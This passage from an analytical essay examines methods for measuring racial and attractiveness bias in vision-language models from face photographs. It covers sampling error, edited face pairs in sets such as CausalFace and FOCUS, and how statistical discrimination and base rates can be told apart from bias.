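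The researchers then asked seven open models 91 questions, such as whether the person was confident or insecure. A model had to choose one of two answers, and the researchers tried the options in every order. On average, the filter made a statistically significant difference to a model's answers in 86.2 percent of the scenarios, though this figure does not measure how large the effects were. Of the scenarios that tested whether models attribute good qualities to attractive people, 94.8 percent showed that they did.

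Gulati and colleagues compared a picture of each person with a filtered version, so differences between people cannot explain the result. The filter might also make people look younger or healthier, in which case the comparison would measure those effects too. They left out commercial models such as GPT-4 because the terms of both face sets forbid submitting the pictures to such models. Kramer (2025) used another set of faces in *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs* and found that ChatGPT also judged attractive people to be more confident, intelligent and sociable. He found no support for an extreme form of race bias in its judgements.

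Attractiveness and face shape can therefore confound a comparison of Black and white portraits, just as a smile can.

### Why more queries don't help

In the following invented example, a model rates how trustworthy people look on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers show it 10 Black faces and 10 white faces, 100 times each. Faces of the same race get different average ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The model's ratings of a single face also vary from one query to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each rating is then

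Y = α + βB + u + ε

B is 1 for a Black face and 0 for a white one, and β is the gap the researchers want to know. The term u stands for whatever is particular to one face, such as a friendly mouth, and it is the same in all 100 queries. The chance variation between queries is ε. The standard error of the gap is

√[2 × (0.6² / 10 + 0.3² / 1,000)] ≈ 0.27

The first fraction is the uncertainty from having only 10 faces of each race, and the second is that from having 1,000 queries for each race. The first is 400 times as large. Running more queries on the same faces reduces only the second, just as repeating an audit with the same two testers could not remove a lasting difference between them.

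| Faces per race | Queries per face | Total queries | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.085 |

Showing 100 faces of each race once gives a far more precise estimate than showing 10 faces of each race 10,000 times, and it takes a thousandth of the queries.

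Researchers who leave out u would treat the 1,000 ratings for each race as independent and calculate a standard error of √[2 × (0.6² + 0.3²) / 1,000], or 0.03, which is nine times too small. Even if the model had no racial bias, about four in five studies analysed this way would report a statistically significant gap.

The correct calculation treats the faces as a random sample from a larger population, just as survey researchers treat the people they interview. Ma and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by the psychologists Judd, Westfall and Kenny, whose title calls the problem "pervasive but largely ignored". In a balanced study like this one, researchers can simply average the 100 ratings of each face, then compare the averages for the 10 Black faces with those for the 10 white faces. With so few faces, the gap has to reach about 0.56 points before they can rule out chance at the usual standard.

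Researchers might instead want to know only how the model treats these 20 people. Then u is not a source of uncertainty, and the standard error is 0.013. But the answer applies only to those 20 portraits, and any two groups of 10 people would probably get different average ratings, even if all 20 were white.

### Sampling in real face sets

The number of faces matters in published studies too. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) asked Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to rate the attractiveness of 102 faces that 2,513 people had already rated. The researchers, who work for a company that sells beauty advice, found that the models ranked the faces much as people did, but that the effect of ethnicity differed from model to model. They used the Face Research Lab London Set, which contains 69 white faces but only 13 Black ones. If one model gave unusually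 low scores to two or three of those 13 people, it could appear to have a racial bias that the others lacked.

Birhane and colleagues used portraits of 93 Black men and 93 white men, which is enough to detect large gaps. For the large model trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, the 16-point gap has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 29 points. The 46-point gap on the smaller model is far too large to come from chance in which men were photographed, but the 4-point gap on the large model trained on 400 million pairs could easily come from it.

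These calculations assume that the faces resemble a random sample, but the Chicago volunteers were people a university laboratory could reach, along with amateur actors and their contacts. Lakshmi and colleagues point out that the Asian volunteers were mostly born in the United States and had East Asian ancestry, so they represent only some of the world's Asian faces. If recruitment brought in more actors from one group than from another, for example, the resulting difference would be a confound, and recruiting more faces in the same way would not remove it.

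Researchers can make their sample less representative when they choose a few faces from the set. Ma and colleagues asked 26 social psychologists how suitable each portrait was for research. The psychologists gave higher ratings to faces that looked more typical of their race, attractive or happy, and lower ratings to faces that looked threatening or unusual.

A preference for typical faces could inflate a racial gap, because people treat members of the same race differently according to how typical they look. Ma, Koltai and colleagues summarize a study of prison sentences in which people with more typically Black features received sentences seven to eight months longer than people with less typical ones, after adjustment for criminal record and the severity of the crime. This held for both Black and white prisoners, although the two groups' average sentences did not differ. Drawing faces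 at random from the database avoids the experts' preferences, but the faces still come only from the people originally recruited.

### What matching and adjusting can repair

To make the groups more alike, researchers can also match each Black face with a white face that has similar ratings and measurements, or adjust for those ratings and measurements in a regression.

Either method can make the estimate more precise. In the example above, with 10 faces per race, if attractiveness accounted for half the variance between faces, adjusting for it would cut the standard error from 0.27 to about 0.19. Doubling the number of faces would have the same effect.

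Adjusting can also remove a confound. Suppose the white faces score 0.4 points higher for attractiveness, and each extra point of attractiveness raises the model's trustworthiness rating by 0.5. Attractiveness then creates a 0.2-point gap in trustworthiness ratings, which the regression subtracts.

This works only if the ratings are fair. Suppose unbiased raters would find the two groups equally attractive, but the actual raters rate every Black face 0.4 lower. The model has learned a similar prejudice from human captions and rates every Black face 0.2 lower for trustworthiness. The numbers are the same as before, so the regression attributes the whole gap to attractiveness and estimates no racial bias, even though the model is biased.

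Matching faces on attractiveness ratings fails in the same way. If raters score Black faces too low, the Black face in a matched pair will be more attractive than the white one. The model's bias toward attractive faces would then hide its bias toward white ones.

Such a bias is plausible because ratings depend on who gives them. When Lakshmi and colleagues asked Indians and Americans to rate Indian and white American faces, both sets of raters judged their own group differently from the other group.

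Software trained on human judgements has the same problem. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) scored photographs of real people for attractiveness with three such programs. White faces scored higher than Black faces by 0.23 standard deviations on the first program, 0.38 on the second and 0.03 on the third. A researcher who adjusted for attractiveness would therefore make a much larger correction with the second program than with the third.

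The Chicago raters were told to compare each face with others of the same race and gender. This partly protects the ratings from this bias, since a rater who follows the instruction has no reason to mark down a whole group, but it also prevents the ratings from showing whether the groups differ. Adjusting for the ratings can make the estimated gap more precise by accounting for differences among Black faces and among white faces, but it cannot correct for one group being more attractive overall.

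Physical measurements avoid raters' opinions, but they cover only what someone thought to measure, and some of the measured features, such as skin brightness and lip fullness, help signal race. Researchers can also adjust for too much. Alvero and colleagues found that white faces made by image generators scored higher than Black ones on all three programs. After they adjusted for age, skin lightness and about 40 other features, 77 percent of the gap remained on one program and 99 percent on another, but the gap vanished on the third. They distrust the last result because most of those features came from the same software as the attractiveness score and may have captured what the score was measuring.

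Comparing two pictures of the same person avoids much of this. A rater who marks down all Black faces by the same amount marks down both the original and the beauty-filtered portrait of a Black man, so the bias cancels out of the difference between the two ratings. The term u largely cancels too, because the face is nearly the same in both pictures. But a beauty filter can show only how attractiveness affects a model's answers. To measure the effect of race this way, researchers would need two pictures of one person that differ in apparent race.

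## Does editing one face into several races isolate race?

A camera cannot photograph the same face as two different races, so researchers generate or edit the faces with software. Anything peculiar to the original face should then not affect the comparison, provided the software changes only the skin, eyes, nose and lips.

### How much a pair helps

Take again the invented model that rates trustworthiness from 1 to 7. With portraits of 10 Black and 10 white people, the standard error of the racial gap was 0.27, and nearly all of it came from differences between individuals. Suppose researchers instead make a Black and a white version of each of 10 source faces, and show the model each picture 100 times. For source face j, the difference between the two average ratings is

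D_j = β + v_j + e_j

β is the average effect of changing the apparent race. The effect won't be the same for every face, and v_j is how far it departs from the average for face j. The chance variation left over from the queries is e_j. The term u, which stood for whatever is particular to one face, has gone because both versions share it. If v has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the ratings of one picture vary by 0.3 between queries as before, the standard error of the average difference is

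√[(0.2² + 2 × 0.3² / 100) / 10] ≈ 0.065

This is about a quarter of the earlier figure. Researchers using portraits of different people would need about 170 of each race to match it.

| Source faces | Queries per picture | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.063 |
| 48 | 1 | 0.068 |
| 48 | 100 | 0.030 |

Repeating queries helps more with edited faces than with unpaired portraits, because the noise between queries is a larger share of the total noise. It still can't make up for having too few faces.

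The example assumes a correlation of 0.94 between the model's average ratings of the two versions of a face. The correlation can be much lower for real pairs. Hausladen and colleagues compared CLIP's scores for versions of the same generated face, using a neutral caption, and found correlations between 0.26 and 0.66. Pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation, so it would reduce the standard error by only 14 to 42 percent for those scores, compared with 76 percent in the invented example.

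Pairing also doesn't remove the effect of a change that the software makes every time. If every Black version looks slightly less friendly, and this lowers its rating by 0.1, the 0.1 becomes part of β. Adding source faces makes the estimate more precise without removing this error, just as extra audits did with a badly matched pair of testers.

### One hundred generated faces

Hausladen and colleagues took their generated images from a set they call CausalFace, which Hao Liang and others published in 2023. The six race and gender versions of each starting face share its proportions, clothing and background as far as the software allows. Each version appears in 30 images: the original, nine that change the age, nine the smile, seven the lighting and four the pose. Liang's team asked nine people about each attribute of each image, and the answers suggested that the changes had worked equally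 well in every group.

To compare how much each attribute affected CLIP, Hausladen and colleagues repeatedly sampled two images that differed only in that attribute and measured how far apart their scores were on eight social dimensions, such as warmth and competence. Switching to a different starting face of the same race and gender moved the scores most, more than changing the race or gender of one face did.

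This result doesn't show that race matters little to CLIP, because the measure ignores direction. Differences between individuals go both ways and average out over many faces, while a smaller effect that always goes against the same group remains in the average.

The effect of race also depended on expression. The least smiling Black women scored lowest of any group on competence, and the most smiling Black women scored highest. A test using only neutral faces would therefore have ranked the groups differently from one using only smiling faces, even with perfectly matched pairs.

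The six groups formed clearly separate clusters on CausalFace but overlapped on two sets of photographs from the internet. Some patterns, such as an unusual change in CLIP's response to Black women as they age, appeared only in the generated faces. Hausladen and colleagues think that uncontrolled smiles, lighting and poses hide these patterns in ordinary photographs. The generator could also have created some of the patterns. If it ages every Black woman in much the same way, the test partly measures CLIP's response to that way of ageing.

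The match was not perfect either. Backgrounds tended to be lightest behind Asian faces and darkest behind white ones, and brightness differed slightly between men and women. Brightness was also correlated with smiling, but correcting for this hardly changed CLIP's scores.

CLIP is an older model, and Hausladen and colleagues tested only one version of it. A more recent experiment suggests that glasses and smiles also strongly affect current chat models' judgements of faces. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B. They used an image generator with ten sliders, each changing one aspect of a face. At each step the model was given two faces that differed on one slider and chose the one that looked, say, more intelligent. The chosen face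 became the starting point for the next step. After thousands of steps, the slider positions showed what kind of face the model tended to choose.

Glasses were the strongest cue for looking intelligent, hardworking and serious, and smiling was the strongest for looking fun and trustworthy. All four models also favoured faces at the less East Asian end of one slider when choosing who looked attractive, trustworthy, intelligent or hardworking. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, Gemini 3 Flash had a median of 0.16 for attractiveness.

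This is evidence of a racial preference, but the slider may change more than race. Software found the sliders by identifying the main ways generated faces differ, as measured by CLIP, and labelled them afterwards. Another slider is labelled "Masculine/Receding Hairline", which combines two traits that a careful experimenter would vary separately.

### Earlier sets of matched scenes

Two earlier image sets matched whole scenes. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) introduced PAIRS, a set of 50 everyday scenes made with the image generator Midjourney, each in four versions showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. Three of the four chat models tested tended to give white people higher social status, and the difference was statistically significant in two. When the models had to choose between a criminal and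 an innocent explanation of a scene, their answers did not differ significantly by race. But when they wrote freely about an image of a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four associated the Black man with crime and none did so for the white woman.

Small differences in the backgrounds remained. Fraser and Kiritchenko argue that a model whose bias grows because of such trivial differences has a problem anyway. That is a fair criticism, but it doesn't help establish that race caused the difference in the model's outputs.

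Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) made a much larger set of about 171,000 images for *SocialCounterfactuals*, using a technique that keeps a picture's layout nearly the same when one word of its description changes. They generated 100 candidate sets of images for each set of descriptions, then filtered them. In a sample of images that varied race and gender, 90.8 percent matched their descriptions before the last filter and 97.5 percent matched afterwards.

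The filter used CLIP, one of the six models tested, and removed sets in which CLIP didn't detect the intended race or gender often enough. The test therefore favoured faces whose race CLIP could easily classify, and these may not be the faces that are easiest for a person or another model to classify.

### Real photographs with edited faces

Chen and colleagues wanted the realism of photographs and the control of generated images. Their image set, FOCUS, has eight source photographs for each of six jobs: chief executive, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. They made the ten versions of each photograph with Gemini 3 Pro Image, a Google image-editing model. They instructed it to change only the face and to keep the expression, approximate age, clothes, pose, lighting and background. It could change the hair if the new face required it, but not in an exaggerated or stereotypical way.

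All 480 images went through the editor, including the white version of a white man. If the set had included the original photographs, traces of editing could have appeared on only one side of a comparison.

Chen and colleagues then had GPT-4o identify the race and gender in a subset of the images. It gave the intended race in 97.9 percent of them and the intended gender in all of them. Like a pretest of names, this shows that the images signal race clearly, at least to another model. It doesn't show whether the editor changed anything else. The researchers also compared the pictures point by point and found more than six times as much difference inside the face as outside it, where the difference was small but not zero.

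REFLECT, the test built on these images, consists of the three tasks described earlier. When the models had to choose between two versions of a photograph, they usually picked men and white people as the higher earners, and women as the people to approach on the street.

The table shows how one-sided the choices were. The ten groups form 45 pairs, and each figure is the share of those pairs in which one group was chosen more than 90 percent of the time.

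| | Higher income | More educated | More comfortable to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 74% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 68% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 63% | 1% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 59% | 16% | 28% |

These figures show that the models chose consistently, but not how differently they judged the faces. A model that estimates one man's income at $100 a year more than another's may pick him every time. Forced choices can turn a small difference into a nearly unanimous result, much as close matching magnified small differences between testers.

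With single portraits, men received higher salary bands than women, and people of most other races received lower ones than white people. The results for education were less consistent. GPT-5 and Llama gave women more education, and Qwen gave men more.

Many of these average differences were too uncertain to rule out chance. Chen and colleagues resampled the source photographs to see how much the results depended on which photographs they had chosen. Across four models and two questions, the 95 percent interval excluded zero in four of eight cases for the racial gap and in one of eight for the gender gap. In the two-picture task, the interval for the racial effect excluded zero in ten of twelve cases.

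The salary test paired each of a job's 80 portraits with each of 50 biographies, giving 24,000 combinations across the six jobs. Changing only the face could change the recommended salary, most of all for chief executives, but the direction of the racial gaps varied by job and model. Across all six jobs, race had a clear effect in Llama (p < 0.001), a borderline one in GPT-5 (p = 0.055) and no detectable one in Gemini (p = 0.47). Gemini's recommendations did differ significantly by race for cooks, nurses and teachers, so opposite effects may have cancelled out in the combined test.

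Even these p-values may be too small. The test treats each combination of a photograph and a biography as a separate cluster, which gives 400 clusters for each job. But there are only eight source photographs per job, and an odd-looking edit of one of them would appear with all 50 biographies. Clustering by photograph would be better, because results that share a photograph aren't independent.

### Do the gaps shrink when the scene stays the same?

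Chen and colleagues compared Gemini's answers on FOCUS with its answers on VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs in which clothing, background and pose vary freely. For each group, they measured how much the model's answers differed from its answers overall, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ p_g ln(p_g / m) + ½ Σ p ln(p / m)

Here p_g is the share of a group's answers that fall on each option, p is the same share for everyone, and m is the average of the two. The sums run over all the options. The result is zero when the group's mix of answers matches the overall mix, and it grows as the two diverge. The figures below appear to be multiplied by 100.

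| | Salary: ordinary photographs | Salary: edited faces | Education: ordinary photographs | Education: edited faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Asian | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For salary, the divergence is smaller with edited faces than with ordinary photographs in all five groups, as we would expect if much of the original difference came from clothes and settings. For education, the divergence falls for white and Asian faces but rises for the other three groups. The context in ordinary photographs may have hidden a difference for those three groups, for example if the Black people photographed happened to be in settings that suggest more schooling.

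Although the divergence fell fivefold, from 19.4 to 3.9, the answers still shifted about half as far, because divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. Suppose a model divides its answers evenly between two salary bands overall. A group with a 40–60 split has a divergence of about 0.5, while a group with a 30–70 split, which is twice as far from even, has a divergence of about 2.1, roughly four times as large. The measure also can't show whether the Black faces received higher or lower answers.

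The two sets also contain different people and scenes, so we can't attribute the whole change to better matching. A cleaner test would edit the faces in each VisBias photograph into every race and compare the answers before and after.

### Which part of race did the software change?

Skin tone is only one of the features that make a face look Black. Lee and Jeon (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Represent Darker-Skinned Black Individuals as More Homogeneous*, tried to separate skin tone from the rest. They took sets of generated faces, each showing the same fictional person with different racial features, and chose a lighter and a darker Black face from each set. Four models wrote 50 short stories about every face. Lee and Jeon then measured how similar the stories were, on the theory that more uniform stories reflect stronger stereotyping.

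Stories about the darker faces were more uniform in GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2, and less uniform in BLIP-3. All four differences were small, between 0.04 and 0.15 standard deviations.

Skin tone may not be the cause. Lee and Jeon sorted the faces by people's ratings of how Black they looked rather than by measured skin tone, because the two were mostly correlated in these images. They acknowledge that the models may have responded to subtler changes in facial features.

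The analysis may also overstate how certain the results are. It lets each set of faces have its own typical level of similarity, which removes u, but it assumes that skin tone has the same effect in every set, which leaves out v. The estimate looks very precise because it uses thousands of comparisons between stories, even though they come from a small number of faces.

*Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found different results with real portraits. It used 40 standardized photographs of Black and white people, which 415 raters had scored for how typical they looked of their race. In three of four models, how typical the faces looked had no detectable effect on how uniform the stories were. Llama 3.2 wrote less uniform stories about more typical faces, although it had written more uniform stories about darker generated faces.

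The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The portraits show different people, so individual differences could hide a small effect that matched pairs reveal. The second study also measured how typical a face looked as a whole, while the first mainly changed skin tone. An effect of skin tone may not be an effect of looking Black in general, and "race" in a study of edited faces means whichever features the software changed.

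### Changes that nobody asked for

Chen and colleagues say that their gaps hold for one editing procedure and are not "a strict causal decomposition isolated from all perceptual correlates". Besides race, the editor may have changed apparent age, expression, hair, collars or parts of the background.

To check for changes in expression, Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model label each face as smiling, neutral or serious, and 12.1 percent of the images differed from the usual expression for their source photograph. When they left these images out and repeated the question about approaching someone on the street, the groups' results correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. Obvious changes of expression are therefore unlikely to explain the original result. But the three labels are too coarse to catch a slightly weaker smile, and the overall rate doesn't show whether changes were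 more common in some races than in others.

Their published checks don't include one for age. Researchers could ask people to guess the age of each version, then estimate the resulting bias by multiplying two numbers:

bias ≈ average difference in apparent age × effect of one year on the model's answer

If the Black versions look two years younger, and each extra year raises a model's salary estimate by $700, apparent age accounts for $1,400 of the gap. The $700 figure can come from images like those in CausalFace, where age varies while race stays fixed. The same calculation works for smiles or brightness.

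Editors can also alter race without being asked to. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), Seo, Hong and colleagues gave 84 portraits to three openly available editors with instructions that did not mention race or skin tone, such as showing the person as a cleaner or a politician. Two vision-language models compared the pictures and rated the skin as lighter in 62 to 71 percent of the results, depending on the editor. The share was 72 to 75 percent for edits of Indian and Black people and 44 percent for edits of white people.

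People rated the lightening as much weaker than the models did. On a scale where 3 means no change, 30 human raters gave the three editors' images average scores of about 3.2, while the models' averages for the same images were between 3.5 and 3.6. The human scores still differed significantly by race.

Gemini 3 Pro Image was not among these editors, so the figures don't apply directly to FOCUS. But they suggest that when an editor adds a smile or a uniform to faces of several races, it may lighten some of the faces more than others. Describing the person's skin, hair and features in the instruction helped. With one editor, it lowered the score for unwanted changes of race by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black portraits, but hardly changed it for white ones.

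A second editor offers a broader check, since two programs are less likely to make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues re-edited 12 of their 48 photographs with GPT-5 Image and repeated the single-portrait task with three models. The racial gaps pointed the same way with both editors every time for two of the six combinations of model and question, three quarters of the time for two others, and half the time for the last two, which is no better than chance. With so few photographs, chance could explain much of the disagreement. The test is therefore weak evidence that the results don't depend on the editor.

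Chen and colleagues also describe the changes in divergence between the two editors as small, at no more than 0.074 on average. On that scale, before multiplying by 100, Gemini's salary divergences for the five races were 0.021 to 0.047, so a change of 0.074 between editors could be larger than the effect being measured.

Researchers could measure this noise by using the editor to make two versions of the same photograph that both show the person as white. Any difference in a model's answers to those two pictures comes from editing or chance, and a gap attributed to race should be clearly larger than that difference.

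### One version of each race

The editor made one image of a Black man from each photograph, so FOCUS shows how models respond to that program's usual way of making a face look Black. Fraser and Kiritchenko make a similar point about PAIRS, whose images rely on stereotypical cues and cover a narrow range of appearances. If the software always produces very typical faces, the test may overstate the gap for people who look less typical. If the software mainly darkens the skin, the test may understate the gap for people who look more typical.

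GPT-4o's score of 97.9 percent doesn't rule out stereotyped edits, because stereotyped faces are also the easiest to recognise. A better check would be to make several versions of a face for each race, with different skin tones and features. People could rate how typical each version looks, and researchers could compare the ratings with ratings of real portraits.

The model that edits the faces, the model that checks them and the model under test may also have learned from similar pictures. If so, all three could associate the same look with Latino men, even if most people, including most Latino men, would not. Having human raters check the edited faces is the obvious safeguard.

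### Faces that don't fit the rest of the picture

The instructions for FOCUS require the body and clothes to stay unchanged, so an edited face can end up on a body that doesn't match it. For gender, Chen and colleagues compared images in which the new face had the same gender as the person in the source photograph with images in which it didn't. The gender gap in salary bands was 0.112 when the genders matched and 0.148 when they didn't. Most of the gap remained without a mismatch, though the mismatch may have widened it.

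They did not report the same test for race. If a white doctor's hands are visible in the source photograph and the editor follows its instructions exactly, the Black version will have white hands. That mismatch might change a model's answer. Researchers could divide the images by the race of the person in the source photograph, or crop them to show only the face. Chen and colleagues cropped theirs and found broadly similar group patterns. The divergences generally changed by no more than 0.03, but that is again about as large as many of the divergences themselves.

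Like the LinkedIn pictures, FOCUS mostly leaves out hairstyles that are associated with race in real life. A model that rates people lower for wearing braids or locs would look fair in such a test. Researchers can measure the effect of hair whether or not they count it as part of race.

To do so, they could make four versions of each photograph: a Black face and a white face, each with braids and with short straight hair. In an invented example, a model recommends these salaries:

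| | Short straight hair | Braids |
|---|---|---|
| White face | $80,000 | $79,000 |
| Black face | $79,000 | $74,000 |

The gap is $1,000 when both faces have short straight hair and $5,000 when both have braids. If most of the Black applicants the model will evaluate wear braids and most of the white ones have short straight hair, the gap between typical applicants is closer to $6,000. An edited pair that keeps the hair short and straight would show only the $1,000 gap.

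## Can a face probe tell racial bias from base rates?

In 2002, the median white worker in the United States earned about $6,700 a year more than the median Black worker. A vision-language model that predicts a higher income for a white face may therefore reflect a population base rate.

Better images can't rule out base rates as the reason for a gap in the model's answers. Even if an editor changed only the features that make a face look Black or white, the two faces would still appear to belong to groups with different average incomes, and the model would have little other information to use. To interpret the gap, researchers need to know what question the model was answering and how much other evidence it had.

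### Four questions that probes mix

A racial gap in a probe's results means something different depending on whether researchers ask the model what is probably true, what people would think, what it would decide, or what the right decision is.

| What the model has to answer | Example | What a racial gap means |
|---|---|---|
| What is probably true | What does this person earn? | The model's answers assume different group averages, which may or may not be accurate |
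| What people would think | Who would most people take for the higher earner? | The model predicts that people judge by race, which may be true of them |
| What the model would decide | What salary do you recommend for this applicant? | The face changed how the model would treat someone, much as a name changes a callback |
| What the right decision is | Does this photograph give a reason to reject the applicant? | An error, if the right answer is the same for everyone |

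Chen and colleagues put three of these questions to the same models. They asked how society would judge in a two-picture task, what the person earned in a salary-band task, and for a recommendation in a hiring task. The answers to one question did not reliably predict the answers to the others. For example, Gemini's choices between pictures were very one-sided, but its recommended salaries showed no overall racial gap.

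*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes descriptive tests, which have factual answers, from normative tests, which depend on values, and from tests that only measure associations. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses only the normative tests from that paper, because a wrong factual answer may come from missing knowledge. *VIGNETTE* (2025) reports separate results for recognition, perception, stereotypes and decisions. The three models it tested were better at recognising who was in a picture, and what they were doing, when the person belonged to a socially dominant group. A gap in later judgements could therefore result from the model misreading the picture.

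The correct answer sometimes differs between groups. Wang and colleagues give the example of the American military draft, which applies to men but not to women, so a model that gave the same answer for both would be wrong about the law.

*FairLens* (2026) sets a standard for questions where appearance should not matter. It has 38 multiple-choice questions about photographs, covering hiring, law and healthcare. Each question has an answer that the researchers consider sound and includes "cannot tell" as an option. By a standard like this, a model that infers someone's competence from a photograph is wrong even if it draws the same conclusion for every race.

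### How much of a gap can accurate averages explain?

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, wrote out a simple version of a model that the economist Edmund Phelps had published in 1972. An employer wants to know a worker's true skill, q, but sees only a test score, y, which includes a random error, u:

y = q + u

The reliability of the score, r, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill:

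r = Var(q) / [Var(q) + Var(u)]

If skill and error both follow bell curves, the employer's best guess is

q̂ = r y + (1 − r) a

where a is the average of the worker's group. With a perfectly reliable score, r is 1 and the group average drops out. With a worthless score, r is 0 and the group average is all the employer has.

The same formula works for a probe that asks about income. Suppose white people in some population earn $60,000 on average and Black people $50,000. A model sees an edited face pair along with other evidence, such as a workplace or a biography, that points to an income of $70,000. The evidence is the same for both faces and has a reliability of 0.8. The best guesses are

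White face: 0.8 × $70,000 + 0.2 × $60,000 = $68,000

Black face: 0.8 × $70,000 + 0.2 × $50,000 = $66,000

The gap is $2,000, or (1 − r) times the $10,000 difference in averages. Accurate use of base rates explains a gap of this size but not a larger one. Across the whole population, the model's average guesses for the two groups would still differ by $10,000, but $8,000 of that would come from differences in the evidence, which a matched pair removes.

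If the model sees only a face, r is close to 0 and accurate base rates could explain the full $10,000. A face-only test therefore leaves the most room for this explanation, even though it may look like the purest test of racial bias.

Researchers also have to choose the right averages. Chen and colleagues' salary-band question states the person's occupation, so the relevant comparison is between Black and white people in the same occupation, such as doctors. If the averages for doctors were only $4,000 apart, accurate base rates would explain $800 of a gap at the same reliability.

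The calculation also assumes that the evidence is equally reliable for both groups. Aigner and Cain note that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college admissions test, predicted Black students' college grades less reliably than white students'. Suppose two groups both average $60,000, but the evidence has a reliability of 0.8 for white people and 0.6 for Black people. When the evidence points to $80,000, the best guesses are $76,000 for the white face and $72,000 for the Black one. When it points to $40,000, they are $44,000 and $48,000. An accurate guesser would therefore guess a higher income for the white face in the first case and for the Black face in the second. A probe that used only impressive biographies would show only the first case, and a reader could mistake that for a general preference for white faces.

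### Testing the explanation with more evidence

If a gap comes from group averages, it should shrink as the other evidence improves, but a fixed markdown that takes the same amount off every estimate for a Black face should not.

Suppose a model estimates a self-employed person's yearly income from a portrait and some monthly bank statements. Monthly income varies, so one statement has a reliability of only 0.5. If the errors in different months are independent, k statements have a reliability of

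r_k = 0.5k / [1 + 0.5(k − 1)]

The table shows the gap each of three models would produce. The first uses the true group averages, which are $10,000 apart. The second uses false averages that are $20,000 apart. The third does not use group averages but subtracts $5,000 whenever the face is Black.

| Statements | Reliability | True averages | False averages | Fixed markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
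| 0 | 0 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 | 0.50 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 3 | 0.75 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 9 | 0.90 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |

With one statement, the model with the markdown produces the same gap as the model with true averages, and with three, it produces the same gap as the model with false averages. Researchers can tell the models apart only by repeating the probe with different amounts of evidence.

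Bohren and colleagues prove a similar result for hiring decisions. A researcher who varies the number of signals can tell how much of the discrimination comes from the employer's preferences, but not which of the employer's beliefs account for the rest or whether those beliefs are true.

The extra signals must be of the same kind, such as five customer reviews instead of one. Adding a test score to an education record doesn't work, because the employer may think the score is more informative for one group and the education for the other. In a face probe, a longer biography with new kinds of detail is likewise a poor substitute for more of the same evidence.

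Researchers can also measure how much weight a model gives to the evidence. If they raise the income shown on the statements by $1,000 and the model's estimate rises by $800, the weight is 0.8. This weight may differ from the statements' true reliability. If it is too low, the model will produce too large a gap even if its averages are correct.

### How false averages can pass for dislike

Now suppose that the model uses the correct weight of 0.8 but the gap is $5,000. The true averages differ by $10,000, which accounts for $2,000. The other $3,000 could be a markdown, the model's equivalent of taste-based discrimination, or it could come from overestimating the difference between the averages. A model that put the averages $25,000 apart would produce the same gap without any markdown, since 0.2 × $25,000 is $5,000.

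This is inaccurate statistical discrimination, and researchers rarely test for it. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Researchers tried to distinguish taste-based from statistical discrimination in 49 of them, but tested whether beliefs were false in only seven.

Researchers can also mistake bias for accurate base rates. A model that assumed equal averages but subtracted $2,000 from its estimate for every Black face would produce exactly the gap that accurate base rates predict.

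Aigner and Cain doubted that mistaken beliefs could explain much discrimination, because competition should drive out employers who keep misjudging workers. Bohren and colleagues reply that false beliefs can last when people get little feedback on their decisions. People may also exaggerate real differences between groups. For example, Florida has a larger share of older people than the rest of the United States, so someone may wrongly conclude that most Floridians are old. A model trained on what people write could pick up such exaggerations.

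In their hiring experiment, Bohren and colleagues also told the employers how each group had performed, and the next wage offers moved in the direction the correct figures implied. Researchers could test a model similarly by asking for each group's average income, then adding the true averages to the prompt and repeating the probe. If false averages caused the excess in the example above, the gap should fall from $5,000 to $2,000. The model's stated averages are weaker evidence than this change in the gap, because they may not be the ones it uses to estimate individual incomes.

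Differences between models can also be evidence against an explanation based on true averages. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a test of 14 language models on résumés without photographs, with 24,024 pairs of applications per model. The racial gap reversed direction between earlier and later generations of models. Real differences between Black and white workers did not reverse in those few years, so accurate averages could explain at most one of the two directions.

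### Accurate is not the same as lawful or fair

American law forbids an employer from offering a Black applicant $2,000 less because of a group average, even an accurate one, since this still treats the applicant differently because of race.

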